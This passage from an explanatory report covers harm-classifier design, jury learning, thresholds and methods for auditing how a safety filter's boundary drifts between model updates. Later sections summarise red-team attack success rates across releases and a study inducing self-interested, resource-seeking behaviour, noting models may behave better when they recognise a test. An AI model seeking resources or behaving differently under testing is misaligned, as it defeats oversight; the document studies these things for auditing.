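The developer then decides who sits on the jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit this description, predicts their ratings and averages them for each jury. The result is the median of these averages. The model represents annotators as individuals, so two Black women on a jury can disagree.

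Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The software predicts each juror's vote, so this method still relies on learned similarity to estimate how an annotator would react to a comment they have never read. Its predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

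Later work improves the predictions. The method in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) predicts about as well as jury learning, or better, and trains roughly twice as fast. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) finds that combinations of traits help explain people's ratings, although an earlier study that used one trait at a time found no benefit.

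Such methods need many ratings of the same item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that with only three annotators, a two-to-one split could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. *PluriHarms* (2026) therefore provides 100 ratings for each prompt and the raters' demographic and psychological traits.

### One joke under three rules

A simpler option is to keep a single score but let each community or user set the threshold. Moderators in *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) repeatedly adjusted a toxicity threshold until it suited their community. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that some Reddit communities were consistently stricter than others about personal attacks, which a local threshold can reproduce. But there were exceptions, such as advice communities that seemed to accept blunt personal guidance others might consider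 intrusive. No threshold on a general score can represent that difference.

To compare the options, suppose someone posts a joke about wheelchair users. Disabled people make up 10% of the raters, and 80% of them object, as do 25% of the other raters. The share of all raters who object is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.305

The table shows what happens under a pooled majority rule, two juries of twelve and two local thresholds.

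| Rule | Expected share who object | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the whole pool | 30.5% | 50% | Allowed |
| Jury with 4 disabled members | 43.3% | 50% | Allowed |
| Jury with 8 disabled members | 61.7% | 50% | Blocked |
| Comedy forum | 30.5% | 40% | Allowed |
| Disability support forum | 30.5% | 25% | Blocked |

A jury with four disabled members out of twelve still allows the joke, even though that is more than three times disabled people's share of the pool. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which here means raising the number of disabled members to about six. The support forum blocks the joke without choosing a jury, by applying a threshold to a pooled score. But a joke that divides the groups can get the same pooled score as one that mildly annoys them all, and no threshold on that score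 can separate the two.

### Who chooses the groups?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between using annotators' answers as evidence and giving annotators the authority to decide, and it places jury learning in the second category. But the developer picks the jurors and so keeps the final authority. A developer who wanted to permit abuse could choose jurors who would tolerate it. An explicit choice of jurors is still better than an accidental one, because others can see it and object.

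A developer also cannot seat jurors from groups missing from the data. The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times their default share of seats. Chen and Lee (2026) had to exclude non-binary respondents from their analysis in *Whose Judgments Count?* because only about 1% of the sample was non-binary.

Chen and Lee used the judgements of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 online comments to simulate moderation teams of twenty. For each comment, a randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. They then measured how much these removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the teams rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

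Even teams that matched the American population protected Black people and lesbian, gay and bisexual people least. The latter did as well as other users only when they held more than about 40% of the seats, or roughly 70% when a majority of five moderators decided. Proportional representation therefore doesn't give a small group equal protection if its standards differ from the majority's. (The simulation measures removals, so it doesn't count the cost to people who wanted a comment to stay.)

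Each group has its own minorities too. In the example, a fifth of the disabled raters don't object to the joke, and a forum that sets its threshold by majority vote can overrule them as easily as a country can. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. This prevents a majority from overriding a group's objections, but the added rules can only make the system stricter, and with enough groups it would resemble the website that had to satisfy the strictest town.

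For some harms, many people would reject any local variation. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) recommends that gaming communities write their own policies but keep a core of common protections. A practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) suggests universal definitions, like those in international law, that moderators apply differently in different cultures. That study also warns that rules designed for enforcement at scale tend to favour dominant norms, so the common core should probably be small.

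The best reason for a single worldwide limit is that the harm falls on people outside the community that would otherwise set the rule. A forum's members can't consent for a child in a sexual image, or for the people of a city that someone plans to attack with nerve gas. An offensive joke mostly affects people who chose to read the forum, although it can also encourage contempt for people who didn't.

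### How do these methods compare with probes?

| Method | Cost and speed | Unforeseen cases | Correcting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Very cheap and fast | Extends harm by learned similarity | Add examples and refit, or move the threshold |
| Written policy | Needs a model to read the policy each time | The model can reason from the policy's purpose, but may misread it | Edit the policy and test it again |
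| Checklist | Needs several answers for each text | May miss harms that no question covers | Find the faulty answer and rewrite the question |
| Chosen jury | Needs many ratings before training | Predicts reactions from those to earlier cases | Change the seats, or collect ratings from new people |
| Local threshold | Adds almost nothing to the cost of the score | The same as the underlying score | Move the threshold, which changes only strictness |

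Cost is a weaker argument for probes than it used to be, at least for short texts. On HateCheck, Paschalides and colleagues paid $1.177 per thousand texts for GPT-6 Sol and $0.033 for Jev, a decision model that did nearly as well. At these prices, checking the 1.14 billion posts that Bluesky carried in ten months would cost about $1.3 million with Sol or $38,000 with Jev. Real posts are often longer and may include pictures, so the cost would be higher. Asking Jev several questions raised its cost by 64% to 139%.

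Speed is a bigger problem, especially for a chatbot that has to stop a harmful answer partway. Sol took a median of 1.4 seconds per text and Jev a third of a second, whereas a probe can score each token as the model produces it. OpenAI also reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and has the policy-reading model review only what they select, so it never checks harmful content that they miss. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a written policy is most useful when a harm is new or examples are scarce.

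Li and colleagues reduce the delay by having a model do most of its reasoning in activations instead of words. Their model ran about 11 times faster than a similar model that wrote out its reasoning. Its verdicts still include the rule that a text broke, so a reviewer can check whether the rule fits. But the reviewer can't read how the model interpreted the rule, because that step takes place in its activations.

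## How can an audit detect that the boundary has moved?

A developer's choice of policy, model and threshold fixes the boundary only until the next update, and companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

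A filter can block a post in September that it allowed in June, even though the written rule hasn't changed. An audit should detect this shift and find its cause, because different causes need different repairs.

### Four kinds of change

Retraining can rearrange a model's activations without changing which messages count as harmful. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, the first of which measures harm, and a probe flags any message whose first number is above 2. It flags a threatening message at (3, 1). After retraining, the second number measures harm instead, so the same message is at (1, 3). The new activations still separate threats from ordinary messages, and a new probe would flag the same messages as before.

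If the developer keeps the old probe, it still measures the first number, which is now 1, so the threat gets through. Although the model has lost nothing, the probe no longer fits it.

Retraining can also change how the model groups cases. If the retrained model groups the threatening message with harmless jokes, a new probe will probably pass it too. Boundary drift is any change over time in the set of cases classified as harmful. Its effect on users is the same whether the cause is the model, an outdated probe or an edited threshold.

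People can also change their minds about whether the message is harmful. The system's verdict is then wrong by the new standard, even though neither the system nor its outputs have changed.

| What changed | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangement of the model's activations | The activations differ, but a refitted probe gives the old verdicts | Refit the probe |
| The fit between an old probe and a new model | The old probe's verdicts change, and refitting restores them | Refit the probe and reset its threshold |
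| The cases that the system treats as harmful | Verdicts still differ after refitting | Find out what the changed cases have in common, then correct or accept the change |
| People's own standard | People label the old cases differently | Decide whether to adopt the new standard, then update the policy and labels |

### Thirty-nine versions of one model

The OLMo research mentioned earlier shows how much activations can move during training. The researchers compared 39 checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo 3 7B, from before training began to the finished chat model. They used the contrast method to build a direction for each of seven kinds of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each direction, they used up to 1,000 harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions. They always used layer 15, which had worked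 best in the finished model.

The directions changed in phases, staying similar at neighbouring checkpoints but with sharp drops in similarity between early pretraining, late pretraining and the chat versions. For all seven harms, they shifted most between the base model, which has learned only to predict text, and the supervised fine-tuned version, which has also learned from example answers how to behave as an assistant. Later training largely preserved the new directions. The researchers didn't know how many training steps separated the base and fine-tuned models, so they couldn't tell how quickly the shift happened.

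The average activations for harmless prompts moved at the same points in training as those for harmful prompts, so most of the movement was probably a rearrangement of the whole activation space rather than a change specific to harm.

The relations between the seven harms were more stable. Within the first few thousand steps, the directions for violence and non-violent crime settled fairly close to a general harm direction built from all seven categories. Privacy was the clearest outlier throughout, and hate speech was also some distance from the general direction. Fine-tuning brought both closer to it, but they remained distinct from it. An auditor who tracked only the general direction could therefore miss a change in how the model represents privacy violations.

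Old probes worked better than the size of these shifts would suggest. When the researchers applied directions from one checkpoint to all the others, those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but did worse on the chat versions. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked well on both. However, this test measured only how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but an old threshold would flag more cases.

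The directions also separated harmful from harmless prompts well above chance before training, when the model's weights were still random. The two collections of prompts used different words, which produce different activations even in a random network. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with new vocabulary, ranking accuracy at early checkpoints fell from about 90% to between 60% and 80% for some harms, but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The untrained model dropped to about chance only on the cleaned prompts described earlier, which keep the phrasing of harmful requests but not the harm. Since an untrained model can score well on the ordinary test, a high score after an update is weak evidence that the probe still works.

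Directions that rank prompts equally well can have very different effects on behaviour. Adding directions from early checkpoints to the finished model produced incoherent text. Adding those from late pretraining changed its refusals modestly, and adding those from the chat versions changed them a great deal. Subtracting a direction never reduced refusals much below their usual rate of 31%.

The study didn't set a threshold or follow borderline cases, so it can't show whether any verdicts changed. The amount of internal drift is a poor substitute. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's rate of harmful answers could rise from 12% to 59% while its internal drift stayed nearly constant, and that harmless training caused more drift.

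### The same prompts across eight releases

Researchers can compare behaviour directly by giving the same prompts to successive models. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix tested two models from each of four developers on 726 prompts, half of which included a picture. The prompts were written by 26 red teamers, people who specialise in getting models to misbehave. The researchers collected 82,256 human ratings of how harmful the answers were. All eight models are now old. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

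| Older and newer model | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The overall rise for GPT combines two opposite changes. Attacks that included a picture succeeded 9% of the time against GPT-4o and 27% against GPT-5, while the success rate of text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%. A company that tested only text would have recorded an improvement.

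The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. Raters gave refusals the lowest harm score, so a model that attempts more answers has more chances to produce a harmful one. Fewer refusals might also have made these models more useful for harmless requests, but the test didn't include any harmless requests.

The raters changed too. Ford and colleagues employed 17 people to rate the older models and 12 to rate the newer ones. If the second panel was stricter, all the newer models would look worse than they were. Strictness can't explain the whole pattern, because two families got worse and two got better, but it could have affected the size of every difference. The statistical analysis allowed for strict and lenient individuals, but if nobody rated both generations, it couldn't reliably distinguish a stricter panel from more harmful models. The researchers could have checked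 this by having the second panel rate some of the older models' answers.

### When people's standard moves

Keeping the same panel doesn't guarantee the same standard. In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) illustrates it with bullying. In the 1970s, the word referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. Its meaning later widened "vertically" to include milder acts, such as unintentional or unrepeated ones, and "horizontally" to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online.

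Lowering a classifier's threshold may be enough to follow a vertical change, because the classifier already scores the milder cases as somewhat harmful. A horizontal change, which adds a new kind of behavior such as shunning, usually requires new examples or a new rule, since the old score may not register that behavior at all.

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened in both ways. In safety engineering, a safe system typically poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Discussions of AI safety now also cover biased hiring, damage to democracy and human extinction, as well as milder harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. These examples show how broadly people now use the word, but they come largely from comparing one field with another. Some of the difference may therefore have existed from the start of AI safety research.

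Concept creep that widens what people count as harm can draw attention to neglected suffering, but it can also make severe cases seem less serious. An auditor who finds that people's standard has moved therefore shouldn't assume that either the old labels or the new ones are right.

Standards can also shift within a single session. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they would have rejected earlier. In further experiments, the same shift occurred even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, or instructed and paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, people's concept of blue narrowed.

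The same thing happened with more complex concepts. As threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening. In the experiment closest to moderation, participants decided whether to approve 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

A successful filter could lead the people who review what it lets through to count more kinds of pictures as pornographic. Suppose reviewers receive 100 pictures, of which 20 are pornographic, and a life drawing is the 21st most explicit. A new filter then removes 18 of the pornographic pictures, so the drawing becomes the third most explicit of 82. If reviewers judge partly by comparison with the other pictures, they become more likely to label the drawing pornographic. A developer who trained the next filter on their labels would then build this wider concept into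 it.

This shift doesn't always occur. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people usually become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. The direction of the effect can depend on whether they learn after each case if they were right, so moderators who see the results of appeals might drift differently from those who don't.

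Software may also drift in the opposite direction from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. On a similar test mixture, it recognised only 61% of the rare category but essentially all of the common one. The network is too simple to support strong conclusions about large language models. Still, as harmful posts become rarer, reviewers could come to count more kinds of post as harmful while a retrained classifier detects fewer kinds.

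### How to run an audit

An audit can start with an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases that the developer rescores whenever the model, probe or policy changes. Clear cases are rarely reclassified, so the set should include many borderline ones, such as posts that scored near the threshold, posts that divided reviewers, and decisions that users appealed. It also needs some random cases, since a new model may flag posts that the old one confidently allowed. Developers should keep the whole set out of training, because otherwise the model may do well only by having learned these particular cases.

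Next, the auditor adds matched pairs that differ in one feature. A pair might be the same insult aimed at women and at another group, as in the earlier tests of measurement invariance, or the same photograph with and without a medical caption. If an update makes the system stricter overall, both members of a pair tend to score higher. If only the insult aimed at women changes classification, the mention of women is the likely cause.

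People from each affected community then label the cases. The auditor should keep every vote, with its date, the rater's group and the rater's instructions. A majority label would hide a change in one small group, and without the instructions nobody could later tell whether people had changed their minds or answered a different question.

Before comparing versions, the auditor has to measure how often verdicts change between runs of the same version. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The simplest way to measure this is to run the same version twice on the whole anchor set. A noise rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low, because borderline cases are the most likely to flip by chance.

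A probe gives nearly the same score each time it processes the same activations, but refitting it on a different sample of examples can change its classifications. The auditor therefore needs a separate estimate of the noise from refitting, based on more than one refit. In the OLMo study, directions fitted to randomly shuffled labels ranked prompts no better than chance on average across 20 shuffles, but individual runs at later checkpoints could still do well or badly by luck.

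The auditor then scores the anchor set with three combinations:

- the old model with the old probe;
- the new model with the old probe;
- the new model with a probe refitted from the original labelled examples.

Comparing the first two shows what users will experience if the developer replaces only the model. The third shows how much of the change disappears with a suitable probe. Everything else should stay the same, including the server if possible, because Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

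Someone then has to read the cases whose verdict changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse. Sorting them by topic, language and group may reveal a pattern that no summary figure would show. The reviewers shouldn't know which system gave which verdict. The auditor should also mix in some unchanged cases, because reviewers who see only changed ones may start looking for reasons to call every case a mistake.

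Finally, the auditor refreshes the human labels by having people judge the old cases again. Some of the original raters should join the new ones, so that the auditor can tell a change of opinion from a change of raters. Each session should contain the same mixture of clear and borderline cases, because the experiments with dots and proposals suggest that a different mixture can shift the standard by itself. The old labels remain useful even if the developer adopts the new ones, because they record the standard people used at the time.

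### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a company replaces the model behind its filter but keeps the old probe. The system flags 300 of the 1,000 cases in the anchor set both before and after the update, but they aren't the same 300 cases.

| | Flagged after | Allowed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Allowed before | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

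The flag rate is 30% both times, so a report that tracked only this rate would not show that 120 verdicts (12%) changed.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, doesn't detect the problem either. If b cases went from flagged to allowed and c went from allowed to flagged, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 60)² / 120 = 0

A value above 3.84 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test measures only whether more cases moved one way than the other, so moves in opposite directions cancel out. If 90 cases had moved one way and 30 the other, the same 12% of verdicts would have changed, but the statistic would be 60² / 120 = 30, which is very strong evidence of a net shift.

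To judge whether 12% is a lot, the auditor compares it with how often two runs of the old system disagree. Suppose they disagree on 2% of the cases. Noise alone should then change about 20 verdicts, and rarely more than 30. The update changed 120, so roughly 100 of the changes are probably real. The filter is no stricter overall, as McNemar's test indicated, but it now enforces a noticeably different boundary.

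The 12% applies to the anchor set and not to ordinary traffic. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 cases are borderline and 600 are clear, and that 114 of the changes were among the borderline ones. The rate of change is then 28.5% for borderline cases and 1% for clear ones. If a twentieth of real traffic is borderline, the expected rate there is

0.05 × 28.5% + 0.95 × 1% = about 2.4%

That may sound small, but it is 24,000 changed verdicts in every million posts.

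The next step is to refit the probe on the new model. Suppose only 35 verdicts now differ from the original ones, and that refitting the probe on the old model typically changes about 30. The remaining difference is then about what we would expect from refitting alone. In that case, the old probe had stopped fitting the model, and the company can restore its former boundary by using the refitted probe.

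If 110 verdicts still differed after refitting, the new model would probably be grouping the cases differently. The auditor might find that most of the newly flagged cases are medical photographs and most of the newly allowed ones are pornographic drawings, in which case a new threshold couldn't correct both mistakes.

The changes may also be improvements. Suppose fresh human labels match the new verdict in 80 of the 120 changed cases and the old verdict in the other 40. The filter now agrees with people in 40 more cases than before, a gain of 4 percentage points. But if most of the cases where the labels match the old verdict came from one community, the update has made the filter worse for that community even though it improved on average.

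### Testing the audit itself

Before relying on a scale, a laboratory checks that its readings are consistent and that they match known weights. In October 2026, Kaplan applied the same idea to measuring changes in a model's behaviour. The study covers the model's own actions, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, but an auditor can use the same methods on a filter that classifies other people's posts.

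The first check is a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions of two small open models, the paired samples differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points on questions about self-interest. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

To obtain known weights, Kaplan trained the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The self-interest questions test whether a model declines options that would expand its own resources or access beyond what its task needs. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. The table shows how its rate of well-behaved answers changed, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how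 far its activations moved along a direction for power-seeking, as a share of the movement in the fully harmful version.

| Harmful share of training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up nearly all of its training data, but the same weights produced steadily worse behaviour when reasoning was turned off.

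The study also reports the smallest drift that it had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance. On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. With only 35 questions about harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Detecting a drift half as large requires four times as many questions.

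By the same formula, if the filter's 1,000 cases are independent, the standard error of the net change in its flag rate is √120 / 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the smallest reliably detectable net shift is about 3.1 points. An auditor who finds no net shift should report this figure too, because the filter could still have become slightly stricter or more lenient.

Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The classifier that scored the answers contributed only between 2% and 16% of it, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge. The judge's biases also matter less than in an ordinary evaluation, because they largely cancel out if the same judge scores both versions in the same way. (They don't cancel if the change falls entirely within something the judge can't recognise.)

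A single overall score can hide drift that separate scores would reveal. In a preliminary run on seven aspects of behaviour, the fully harmful training lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. This is a good reason for an audit of a harm filter to report changes separately for each kind of content and each community.

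The study covers two small models and drift that the researcher caused on purpose. Its questions also look like test questions, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could still pass after drifting.

### What audits of outputs and activations miss

An audit of outputs measures what users encounter, but only under the settings the auditor tests. The version of Qwen with 75% harmful training would have passed in its default configuration. Just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced its measured drift from about 21 points to 5. A company that later turned reasoning off to save money would expose its users to behaviour the audit never measured. Kaplan therefore recommends testing such models with reasoning on and off. The same applies to a language model that reasons about a policy before classifying a post.

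An audit that records only verdicts also misses score changes that stop short of the threshold. If an update raises the scores of thousands of posts from 0.10 to just below a threshold of 0.90, no verdict changes, but the next small update could cause them all to be flagged at once. An auditor who records scores as well as verdicts can notice the rise before that happens.

Activations can reveal a change before it appears in the outputs, as they did for Qwen, but they don't show whether the change is harmful. Training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without making its answers more self-interested, and harmful advice added a further shift about half as large. To interpret such a reading, an auditor needs a comparison model with the same amount of harmless training.

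Internal readings can also seem more precise than they are. Changing the test prompts changed Kaplan's readings by only 1% to 3% of the full shift, but retraining the model with a different random seed changed some of them by about 20%. An auditor with only one trained version can't measure the variation between seeds. Outside auditors usually can't read the activations at all, but if the model reasons, they can recover some of the same information by testing it with reasoning off.

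An audit of activations also misses everything that happens after the model computes them. Bluesky could change which posts it hides by editing its thresholds or the order of its rules, without changing any post's activations. An audit of outputs would catch that change. But if most disabled people once accepted a joke and later came to see it as cruel, neither audit would detect the change, because the joke's activations, score and verdict would all stay the same. The auditor would find out only by asking them again.
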